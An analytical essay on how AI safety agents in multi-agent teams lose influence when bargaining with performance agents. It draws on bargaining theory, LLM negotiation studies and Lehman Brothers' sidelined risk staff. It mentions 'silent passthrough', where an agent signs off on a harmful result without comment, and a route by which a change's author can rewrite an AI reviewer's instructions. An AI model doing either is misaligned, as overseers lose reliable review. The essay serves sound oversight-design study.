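# Does a Dedicated Safety Agent Keep Its Influence When It Negotiates Against Performance Agents?

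## What is a dedicated safety agent, and how can its influence be measured?

A dedicated safety agent is an AI agent assigned to prevent harm, however much that reduces output. It works alongside performance agents, which are assigned output goals such as revenue, speed or task completion. Companies have long divided work similarly between risk or compliance units and business units. Developers of multi-agent AI systems now do the same, which raises the question of whether the safety agent keeps any real influence when it has to negotiate with the performance agents.

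A task in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows how such differences arise. Teams of AI agents had to write a program that reads intensive-care records and decides whether to treat each patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or discharge them. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the sepsis cases.

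In the experiment, every agent knew about both goals. Suppose instead that one agent is responsible for the cost and another for the missed cases. The first builds a program that treats 14 patients and the second objects, although neither is wrong about the facts. The outcome depends on what the second agent is allowed to do about it, and on whether the first has to take the objection into account.

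### Agents, teams and roles

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent as a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) running in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result and starts again. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can each affect what the others do or know, for example by sending messages or writing to files the others read.

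The same model can serve as a safety agent or a performance agent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "agent" to mean a single language model given a role through a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues built, a team's designer chooses each agent's model, the prompt that sets out its responsibilities, its tools, the other agents it can reach, and any starting tasks. An agent's tools determine its permissions. In their standard team, a project manager could read the shared files but not edit them, while eight coders could do both. The coders could not message one another directly. Each agent had its own conversation history, so it learned about the others' work only through messages and shared files.

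All nine agents in a team ran on the same model. A safety agent and the performance agent it disagrees with may therefore be copies of the same model with different instructions and permissions. This makes the safety role equally easy to create and alter.

### The ladder of authority

In the weakest role, an advisory one, an agent has a right to be heard but no power over the decision. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot code review, which comments on changes that programmers propose through "pull requests". According to GitHub, these comments do not by default count towards the approvals that a change may need before it joins the main code. The programmer can hide the comments, and Copilot cannot see any replies to them.

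The next level of authority is review, where the safety agent can send work back. In some of the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, a coder could not mark a subtask as finished until a reviewer approved it, and had to revise it whenever the reviewer asked for changes. This approval was required for each subtask, but not for the finished program.

An approval right goes further, because the decision cannot go ahead without the safety agent's consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes something close to this in a tool for programmers. An automated check examines each action that the working agent proposes and blocks the risky ones, after which the agent looks for another route. The check controls whether each action goes ahead, but it doesn't determine what the agent tries next. An approval that only counts towards a total is weaker still.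 GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) reports that, since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give an approval that counts towards the number a change requires. If a human colleague can supply that approval instead, Copilot cannot block the change by withholding its own.

The highest level is a repair right, the power to change other agents' work directly. Srinivasan and colleagues gave this power to one of the eight coders, a "designated safety lead" that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could modify any file.

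Much of the difference between these rungs is the default, or what happens if the parties do not agree. The disputed work goes ahead if the safety agent has only an advisory role, but stops if the agent has an approval right, unless a higher authority overrides the objection. A repair right lets the safety agent fix the problem without persuading anyone, although another coder may be able to change the file back in a shared workspace.

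### Position and influence

Holding a place on this ladder does not guarantee any effect on outcomes. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, drew this distinction in 1957. Dahl called the resources that a person can draw on, such as a president's right to veto laws, the "base" of power, and described the base as inert until somebody uses it. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

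influence = P(outcome, if the agent acts) − P(outcome, if the agent does not act)

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor recommends the book and the chance stays at 1%, the professor has no influence. If the professor threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99%, the influence is 0.98, even though the professor's position is the same in both cases.

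Dahl also pointed out that influence requires some connection between the parties. AI agents can lose that connection. In some of the teams that Shen and colleagues ran, agents that refused to take part in a project stopped receiving emails from the others, though their roles had not changed. Dahl also warned about what he called the chameleon, a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote and then votes the same way. Any ranking based on how often the Senate agrees with each member will put this senator at the top, although the senator has influenced nobody. A safety agent that asks only for what the team was going to do anyway would have an equally good record.

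*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) measures influence in much the same way. One model labels an item, sees another model's label and explanation, and labels the item again. Over many repetitions, the paper records how far the probability of each answer shifts. It counts shifts away from the other model's answer separately, as "backfiring". A safety agent's objections could also backfire by making the other agents more likely to proceed.

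The natural way to measure a safety agent's influence on a whole team is to compare the team's outcomes with and without it, but "without" can mean several things. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing an agent, swapping its model, improving its prompt, and asking a language model to estimate what would happen without it. The methods ranked agents' importance differently. Removal, for instance, concentrates credit on agents that coordinate the others, because little works without them. The language model estimates were unreliable. On a planning task based on Minecraft, they didn't match the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, and most of these errors were predictions of success when the team failed.

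The most informative way to measure a safety agent's influence is probably to compare its team with the same team when that agent has an ordinary role. Removing the agent altogether also removes a worker, which makes the result harder to interpret. The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues allows this comparison because the safety lead is one of eight coders who would be on the team anyway. They also ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. Researchers who study human institutions can rarely make such a comparison. Cameron observes in *The Presidential Veto* that nobody can directly measure what the veto does for American presidents, because every president has had one.

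### Three factors

Repeated runs are practical in an experiment, but less so for a system in daily use. There, the record of past decisions offers an approximation. A safety agent changes a decision when the decision reaches it, it objects, and the objection succeeds. This gives a simple product:

influence ≈ referral share × objection rate × success rate

The referral share is the fraction of all decisions that reach the safety agent. The objection rate is the fraction of referred decisions that it objects to, and the success rate is the fraction of its objections that change the decision.

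The figures below are invented for illustration. Of 100 decisions, 40 reach the safety agent, which objects to 10 and changes 6. Its influence is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6% of decisions. The other rows halve one factor at a time.

| | Referred | Objections | Changed | Success rate | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Half the referral share | 20 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.03 |
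| Half the objection rate | 40 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.03 |
| Half the success rate | 40 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.03 |

Influence falls by half in each case, but the success rate changes only in the last row. A manager who tracked only how often the team accepts the safety agent's objections would miss the drop in the other two. The same manager could also miss erosion, a gradual fall in influence while the agent's formal role stays the same.

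Referrals can fall for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's performance. In July 2026, GitHub released Code Quality, a product that, when switched on, automatically requested a Copilot review of every pull request to a project's main code. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice. In August, GitHub turned off the automatic requests, including in projects that already had them (GitHub, 2026). Copilot could review code as well as before, but somebody in those projects now had to request the review.

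The product matches Dahl's definition only if each changed decision would otherwise have stood and the performance agents do not adjust their work before submitting it. The product also gives every decision the same weight. Cameron describes this problem in counts of vetoes. President Truman vetoed both the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labour law, and a bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian, and a simple count treats the two alike. Similarly, a safety agent that wins many small disputes but loses the few serious ones would look more influential than it is. Weighting decisions by the harm at stake would help if someone other than the parties sets the weights.

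### What a low objection rate can mean

A fall in objections is especially hard to interpret. The work may have become safer, perhaps because the performance agents have learned what the safety agent will reject. The presidential veto seems to work this way. Cameron reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, although the rate reached 20% for very important bills when the opposing party controlled Congress. Congress often changes a bill in advance to avoid a veto, so the veto can shape laws that no president rejects. In such cases, the three-factor product understates influence, possibly by a lot.

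But the safety agent may also have stopped objecting to dangerous proposals. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for a pattern they call "silent passthrough", in which an agent sees a harmful result, says nothing and signs off. Or the designers may have set a high threshold for comment. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews and stays silent in the other 29%, on the principle that silence is better than noise. The count of objections is the same under each explanation, so an evaluator has to examine the work itself to tell them apart, especially whether the proposals that reach the safety agent have become less dangerous.

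More influence is not always better, because a safety agent can be wrong. In the sepsis task, a program that treats all 100 patients catches every case and earns a perfect safety score. It also costs $4,000 per patient, the maximum possible, and treats 72 people who do not have sepsis. A safety agent that forced this result on the team would have great influence by any of the measures above. Whether it should have that much depends on how often its objections are correct and how serious the mistakes in each direction are, and the three factors do not measure either of these.

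### Evidence from companies

Much of the evidence on safety roles concerns people, including research on which powers make a bank's risk function effective. Some of it should carry over to AI agents. Reid and colleagues list several practices that do, such as audit trails and separating duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve an important action. These practices depend on who sees what and who must consent, which also matters when the staff are replaced by software.

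Evidence about personal motives is less likely to apply to AI agents, which have no salary or career to protect. Reid and colleagues note that the threat of dismissal or liability does not apply to them. They also warn that many copies of one agent can share a single flaw, whereas human colleagues are more likely to make different mistakes. AI agents also face a pressure that compliance officers do not, because other people or agents may be able to change their prompt, memory or model. For example, according to GitHub, when Copilot reviews a proposed change, it reads the project's custom review instructions from the version of the code that includes the change. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets the author of a change rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same request.

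## What does bargaining theory predict for a safety agent?

Bargaining theory concerns what two parties will agree on when both would gain from a deal but each prefers a different one. It implies that the outcome of a safety agent's negotiation depends less on who is right about the risk than on what each side would lose if they failed to agree.

Nash (1950) gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *The Bargaining Problem*. Each person gets some amount of satisfaction, or utility, from each possible agreement, and some from the default, in which they do not cooperate. A person's gain from an agreement is their utility under it minus their utility under the default. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains.

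Nash derived the product rule from a few conditions on what two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, could expect. They do not settle on one agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen does not change their choice. Doubling all of one person's utility numbers does not change the result either, because Nash treated the scale of each person's utility as arbitrary. Only the product rule meets all of these conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and derived a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two rules can give different answers, but they give the same one in the example below.

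In the simple case that Nash analysed, neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A safety agent with an approval right is roughly in this position. But if the safety agent can only advise, the performance agent gets the outcome it prefers when they don't agree, so the safety agent has almost nothing to bargain with.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are an illustration and do not describe any real system. A performance agent and a safety agent have to agree on the risk level of a software release, x, which lies between 0 and 1. The performance agent's payoff is x and the safety agent's is 1 − x. If they do not agree, the release goes ahead at a default risk level d, but the deadlock costs the performance agent cP and the safety agent cS. Their gains from agreeing on x are therefore:

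performance agent: x − (d − cP) = x − d + cP

safety agent: (1 − x) − (1 − d − cS) = d − x + cS

The two gains add up to cP + cS whatever the value of x, so the agents are in effect dividing the costs that they save by avoiding deadlock. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal. Setting the gains equal gives:

x = d + (cS − cP)/2

Suppose the default is 0.2 and deadlock lowers the safety agent's payoff by 0.3 and the performance agent's by 0.1. The agents settle at 0.2 + (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Each gains 0.2 compared with deadlock, so the product of their gains is 0.04. If they had stayed at the default, the gains would have been 0.1 and 0.3, with a product of only 0.03.

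The safety agent has accepted more risk than the default, although nobody has shown that the extra risk is worth taking. It conceded because deadlock would have been worse for it.

One such concession may not matter much, but teams often start from what they did last time, so a settlement can become the default for the next negotiation. The table shows the risk level over five rounds under four sets of assumptions. In the last column, the two deadlock costs are swapped.

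| Round | Default moves, deadlock costs safety agent more | Default fixed at 0.2, same costs | Default moves, equal costs | Default moves, deadlock costs performance agent more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In the first case, the safety agent's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.3. But in every round, settling gives it 0.2 more than deadlock would, so no single settlement looks like a mistake. This is a simple model of erosion, because the agent's formal role does not change between round one and round five. With a fixed default, the safety agent makes the same concession each time, but the concessions do not accumulate. Drift also stops if deadlock lowers both sides' payoffs equally, and reverses if it lowers the performance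 agent's payoff more. The reversal is not necessarily an improvement, since a risk level of zero may mean something like the sepsis program that treats every patient.

The agents in this example consider only the current round. A safety agent that looked ahead would resist more, because a concession now also worsens its later defaults. The performance agent would push harder for the same reason. If both value each round at 90% of the one before, a permanent rise in risk matters ten times as much to each side as a rise that lasts one round, while the loss from one more round of deadlock is unchanged. The same difference in deadlock losses therefore produces a step only a tenth as large, 0.01 per round instead of 0.1. Foresight slows the drift, but risk would still rise from 0.2 to 0.7 in only 50 rounds.

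### Patience and the right to propose

The Nash solution identifies where the parties end up, but not how they get there. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a specific procedure in which two players divide a pie by taking turns to make offers. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a slice keeps if it arrives one round later. A patient player has a discount factor close to 1. If the first player to propose has the factor δ1 and the other has δ2, the first player's share is:

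(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

When both players' discount factors are 0.9, the first player gets about 53% of the pie. If the other player's factor drops to 0.7, the first player's share rises to 81%. A safety agent under pressure to finish a review today is like that less patient player. The pressure weakens its position even if it never misses the deadline, because the players in the model agree at once, on terms that reflect how each would fare if they delayed.

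Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round of bargaining, which gives a much harsher result. The first player takes the whole pie if it loses less per round than the other player, but if it loses more, it keeps only an amount equal to the other's loss per round. If the pie has size 1 and the safety agent loses 0.3 per round while the performance agent loses 0.1, the safety agent would get at most 0.1.

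People seem to bargain less extremely than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. The model that fitted the data best included a bias towards refusing unfair offers. If AI agents share this bias, a safety agent would benefit from it when it is the weaker side.

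Taking turns protects players because anyone who dislikes an offer can respond with another. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled a case without this protection. An official who wants the largest possible budget puts a single proposal to the voters, and if a majority rejects it, spending reverts to a fallback level. The official therefore asks for the most that a majority will still prefer to the fallback, and the worse the fallback, the more the official can get. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on its replacement, even though the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one.

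The same power has a large effect in the release example. If the performance agent could make one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it would ask for a risk level of d + cS = 0.5, which would leave the safety agent no better off than a deadlock. If the safety agent made the proposal, it would ask for d − cP = 0.1. If the performance agent made every proposal and each settlement became the next default, risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.8, and reach the maximum of 1 in the third round.

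In a software team, the performance agent usually makes the proposals because it writes the code, and the safety agent reacts. A repair right changes this by letting the safety agent propose its own version, which a power to block, like that of the automated check in Claude Code, does not.

Romer and Rosenthal considered only a single vote, so the repeated version here goes beyond their model. (A section of *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) deals with how an official could exploit a sequence of elections.) But one of their cases has a default that does not follow past settlements. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, so winning a large budget one year did not raise the default for the next. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low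 1916 base would have higher budgets, because their voters faced a worse default.

### What makes deadlock costly for the safety agent

In the formula, x depends only on the difference between the two deadlock costs. An approval right should make this difference favourable to the safety agent, because stalled work earns nothing and the performance agent bears that loss. In practice, the safety agent can end up bearing the cost instead.

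One reason is that the safety agent can be blamed for delays. Everyone can see a late release and what caused it, but the safety agent can rarely point to the harm that the delay prevented, because that harm never happened. If a manager responds to every stalled release by asking the safety side to explain itself, part of the burden of the delay shifts to the safety agent, and its approval right loses some of its value even though the rules haven't changed. This is one way formal authority can differ from real authority.

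If the safety agent is known for obstruction, performance agents have a reason to avoid referring decisions to it, or to describe them as routine. A single deadlock can then reduce the referral share for months. The safety agent may therefore do better to give way on a minor issue than to miss more serious ones later. Such concessions can each be sensible and still produce the drift in the table.

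Replacement can affect an AI agent's behaviour even if the agent, unlike a person, does not fear it. Suppose a company swaps the model or rewrites the prompt whenever its safety agent holds up too many releases. After several such changes, the remaining agent will settle easily, much as if it had a lot to lose from deadlock. Designers can create the same effect directly by telling a safety agent to help the team meet its deadlines.

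How much each side loses from delay may also depend on what the parties do during the deadlock. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds this possibility to the model of alternating offers. It shows that sufficiently patient players can then reach many different outcomes, some of them wasteful, and that long delays are possible even between fully rational and informed players. For example, a performance agent could reduce its own losses by turning to other work while it waits, or increase the safety agent's losses by sending it a stream of urgent requests. The formula for x assumes that neither side can do this. When they can, the theory still identifies what gives each side leverage, but it no longer predicts a single settlement.

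### Several issues and several performance agents

So far, the agents have negotiated over one number, where whatever one gains the other loses. When they negotiate over several issues, they can trade. Nash gave the example of Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill but only 1 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, by their own valuations.

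A safety agent could benefit from similar trades. Suppose it disagrees with a performance agent about whether a new feature may read customers' payment details, and about whether the release must wait for another week of tests. The first issue is worth 8 points to the safety agent and 2 to the performance agent, and the second is worth 2 to the safety agent and 8 to the performance agent. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to it, both get 8. Such trades help most when the potential harm is concentrated in a few decisions that the safety agent can identify.

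However, an agent whose only task is to prevent harm has little to offer except the acceptance of some other risk. If the shorter tests then become standard practice, the safety agent has made a permanent concession in return for one that may apply to a single feature, and it has lost something it could have traded next time. Some risks may be better left out of such trades altogether and given a fixed limit.

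It is also unclear how well AI agents trade concessions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) studied language-model agents negotiating over several issues. The agents often worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately, but did not reliably use them to make trades. Telling an agent what its partner wanted shifted the agreements modestly and sometimes made them slightly better overall, but did not reliably help that agent.

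A safety agent may also face several performance agents. Suppose it negotiates with three in turn, and each settlement becomes the default for the next negotiation. With the original losses from deadlock, risk rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after one negotiation with each. The safety agent goes through the same series of negotiations as before, but the risk rises in a third of the time.

Joint negotiations can also be worse for the safety agent because performance agents gain weight through numbers alone, without bringing a new interest or argument. The two-person product rule extends to larger groups, with one gain for each party. If three performance agents with identical interests all have to agree with the safety agent, their gain enters the product three times. In the release example, this raises the first settlement from 0.3 to 0.4. If deadlock lowers every agent's payoff by 0.2, a single performance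 agent would get no concession, but three would raise the risk level from 0.2 to 0.3.

Having several performance agents can also help the safety agent. If the safety agent can approve only a limited amount of risk in total, the performance agents have to compete for its approval, and one that refuses to compromise may lose that approval to another. The performance agents then lose more from deadlock. This works only if they cannot renegotiate the limit on total risk.

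### Experiments with AI agents

No published experiment seems to have measured which side gives way when an explicit safety negotiator bargains with an explicit performance negotiator. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with collective values through deliberation, comes closest. The personas it lists for its agents include one that minimises any risk, even if the outcome is worse, and one that embraces high-risk, high-reward strategies. Most other experiments concern prices and contracts. They can test the general theory and whether a more capable model gets better terms, but they involve opponents with separate owners rather than colleagues on the same team.

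*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) has the most detailed test of capability, with 9,840 negotiations between AI agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In one part of the experiment, GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same company. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the joint profit as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini got only 35.2% in that role. As the seller, GPT-5.2 also held out 0.43 rounds longer on average.

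Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage in a market for real goods. For one week, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

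The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If a company gave its safety agent a weaker model than its performance agents, its managers might not notice either, especially since they would rarely see the same dispute settled twice.

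Older models show the same pattern, though the size of the effect depends on whether the weaker model is selling or buying. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate the prices of electronics, cars and houses. They paired a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones and compared results on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weaker sellers earned about 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it negotiated with itself. Weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more.

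Models differ in how they bargain as well as in capability. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. Qwen3-Max is highly capable, but as a seller it tended to make passive offers slightly above its costs. A general capability score may therefore be a poor guide to how firmly a safety agent will bargain. Giving both sides the same model, as in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built, removes this difference but not the effects of their instructions or of what each side would lose in a deadlock.

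In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience mattered more than capability, as the theory predicts. They set each agent's patience through a discount factor in its prompt and told both agents what the factors were. The buyer got 70.9% of the profit on average when it was the more patient side and 40.2% when the seller was. The theoretical benchmarks were about 91% and 13%, so the shares moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an equal split. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's main factors could explain, although this was only about 14% of the total variation.

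A designer can set a safety agent's patience in its prompt. A company may lose a lot of money when a release is late, but it doesn't have to pass this urgency on to the agent that reviews the release. More patience is not always better, though. When delay cost the company little, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their prompt understated their patience, while no model did so as a seller. A designer would therefore have to test the specific model in the role it will play.

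Making the first offer had almost no effect. Buyers got 54.1% of the profit when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. This doesn't contradict Romer and Rosenthal, because the agents could always make a counteroffer. An experiment without counteroffers would be a better guide to a safety agent that can only accept or reject finished work.

Some models have responded much less sensibly to bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers varied each side's time pressure and its alternative if the negotiation failed (the equivalent of the default). When the prompt also included details of the house and the local market, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano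 settled at $235,000 both when the seller had the advantage and when the buyer did. A better default would have done little for a safety agent built on either model. *LLM Rationalis?* concludes that bargaining does not improve with better models, but the later results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that it does.

Instructions about bargaining style have mixed effects. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its prices once the researchers had accounted for higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences in a competition where 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Over about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warm, friendly prompts reached more deals but got less out of each one, while dominant agents got more. A friendly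 safety agent might therefore avoid deadlock and keep good relations with the team, but get weaker terms in each settlement. Adding software around a model may also help. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark on which several leading models were competitive with trained human negotiators, reports large gains for weaker models from such additions.

A safety agent also has to be able to refuse. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, which was reasonable because a profitable deal was always possible. But the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, although their prompts told them to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Zhu and colleagues tested refusal more directly by giving some buyers a budget below the seller's own cost, so that any sale would break at least one side's instructions.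 The small model Qwen2.5-7B still sold below cost in almost 18.5% of these cases. Even o4-mini, which kept to its limit at every other budget level, sometimes broke it at this one.

A limit can also weaken the agent that holds it. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and tended to accept any price within their budget. Many revealed the budget when the seller asked, although their instructions discouraged it, and some sellers then demanded that amount even when it exceeded the listed price. A safety agent with a maximum acceptable risk level could make the same mistake, and that maximum could become the team's usual level of risk.

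## How have companies sidelined their own risk and compliance staff?

Banks also set a maximum level of risk for their risk functions to enforce. At Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, managers raised that maximum three times in a year. Inquiries into Lehman and three other banks, all of which had a risk function at the time, describe several ways the banks bypassed their risk staff, including leaving a large deal out of the figures, tolerating known breaches and going without a chief risk officer.

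### How Lehman's limit moved

In 2006, Lehman's executives decided to hold more assets for the long term instead of selling them quickly. They expanded in commercial property, private equity and leveraged loans (loans to companies already heavily in debt, often to fund a takeover). The bank's net assets grew by 48% between the end of 2006 and early 2008. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, investigated for the bankruptcy court what happened to Lehman's risk controls during this growth.

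Every day, Lehman's staff combined the bank's main risks into a single dollar figure and compared it with a firm-wide limit. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2010), Valukas reported that Lehman had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the bank could not exceed this limit under any circumstances. Inside the bank, most people understood that senior managers could temporarily allow a breach or raise the limit. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, therefore had an advisory role, although the SEC had reason to think the limit gave her something closer to an approval right.

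Her function also depended on the people it was supposed to check. According to the same testimony, in 2006 and 2007 it reported to the head of a business line rather than directly to senior management. In 2006, one executive, David Goldfarb, had a title that covered both risk and the bank's investments with its own money. That September, a risk manager wrote in an email that Goldfarb and others were pushing to take on more property risk, perhaps twice as much.

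At the end of 2006, the firm-wide limit was $2.3 billion. Antoncic argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion for the coming year, but the senior managers settled on $3.3 billion. They also changed how they calculated the limit. The old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower. They raised the limit to $3.5 billion in September 2007, and by December it was $4 billion.

This looks like the drift in the bargaining example, where each settlement becomes the default for the next negotiation. But some of the increase also had a business reason. Lehman tied the limit to expected revenue, reasoning that a bank earning more can afford to lose more. Managers calculated that revenue justified each rise, though they sometimes adjusted the formula to get that result. Antoncic questioned the rise to $3.5 billion because she thought revenue might slow.

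Her influence on the first increase is hard to judge because nobody knows what limit the other managers would have set without her. Valukas describes the $3.3 billion limit as apparently a compromise, so they may have wanted even more.

Her objections to the size of individual loans clearly failed. Lehman had a "single transaction limit", which capped both the size of a leveraged loan and the amount the bank could lose on it. Because Lehman had less capital than its competitors, its cap was lower than theirs and kept it out of some large deals. In late 2006, management decided to stop enforcing the cap. Antoncic objected, as did Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business that made the loans. The chief executive, Richard Fuld, and two other top executives overruled them. By July 2007, Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the cap on losses, some of them by a factor of six. On 24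 of the largest deals, it had committed roughly $10 billion more than the cap would have allowed.

Lehman also exceeded its limits for whole lines of business, eventually by 70% for commercial property and 100% for leveraged loans. The head of the property group told Valukas that management had decided not to hold the group to any such limit. In June 2007, one of the group's managers complained of feeling trapped because senior executives wanted more growth when the group was already over its limits. The SEC knew that Lehman was exceeding limits but did not second-guess the bank's decisions as long as staff reported the breaches to the right managers.

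### What happened to people who objected

Some of the strongest opposition to the leveraged loans came from within the business. Michael Gelband, the head of Lehman's fixed income division, thought many of the loans were too risky for what they would earn. Fuld saw Gelband's concerns as an internal fight over profit, because the division received credit for only half of the income from the loans, while the investment bankers who arranged them received the other half and bore none of the risk. Other agents could dismiss a safety agent's objections in a similar way, since its instructions tell it to object.

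Gelband left the post in May 2007. Valukas found several reasons, including that Gelband had not pursued growth aggressively enough, though Fuld disputed this account. Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, quickly concluded that the loan business was far too large. But Kirk believed that Gelband had lost the job partly for opposing the loans, and Nagioff expected to get only one chance to persuade Fuld, so the two moved slowly in opposing the loans themselves.

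On May 31, Nagioff showed Fuld a stress test that staff had prepared for the meeting. It estimated that the bank could lose $3.2 billion on the loans in a severe downturn. Fuld was surprised and concerned. Four weeks later, he and two colleagues authorised a plan to cut the bank's loan commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Lehman entered into another $25.4 billion of commitments before it stopped making them in August.

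Nagioff's objection succeeded where Antoncic's had failed, perhaps because he headed the division that carried the loans and he estimated the size of the loss. Even so, the lending may have stopped for reasons other than the plan. In late July, Lehman's own projections showed that it would run short of long-term funding, and the market for leveraged loans collapsed at about the same time.

### Decisions that bypassed the risk staff

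In May 2007, Lehman and a partner committed to buying Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22 billion. It was Lehman's largest property deal. The riskiest part of Lehman's contribution was $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake it planned to resell within months. Senior executives discussed the deal repeatedly and insisted that another bank share the cost, but the risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input. Nobody systematically calculated beforehand how the deal would affect the bank's total risk, although the deal's size alone made clear that Lehman would exceed its risk limits.

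For almost three months, Lehman's daily risk figure left out the bridge equity. With it, Lehman would have been over its limit for much of that time. The risk staff omitted it because their first calculations gave widely different results that they considered unreasonable; it doesn't seem to have been a trick by the business side. Antoncic told Valukas that she had not known about the omission and "hit the roof" when she found out.

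The bank's regular stress tests had a wider gap, because they excluded commercial property and private equity. Lehman introduced the tests in about 2005 for stocks, bonds and other freely traded assets, and the exclusion made little difference while the bank owned little property or private equity. As these holdings grew, the unchanged tests covered less and less of the bank's risk. They also left out, apparently by accident, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. Staff ran trial tests on the missing assets in 2008, but senior management never saw the results. One test showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity.

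An AI safety agent's referral share would fall in the same way if the agent reviewed every change to a company's main program but the performance agents started doing more of their work elsewhere.

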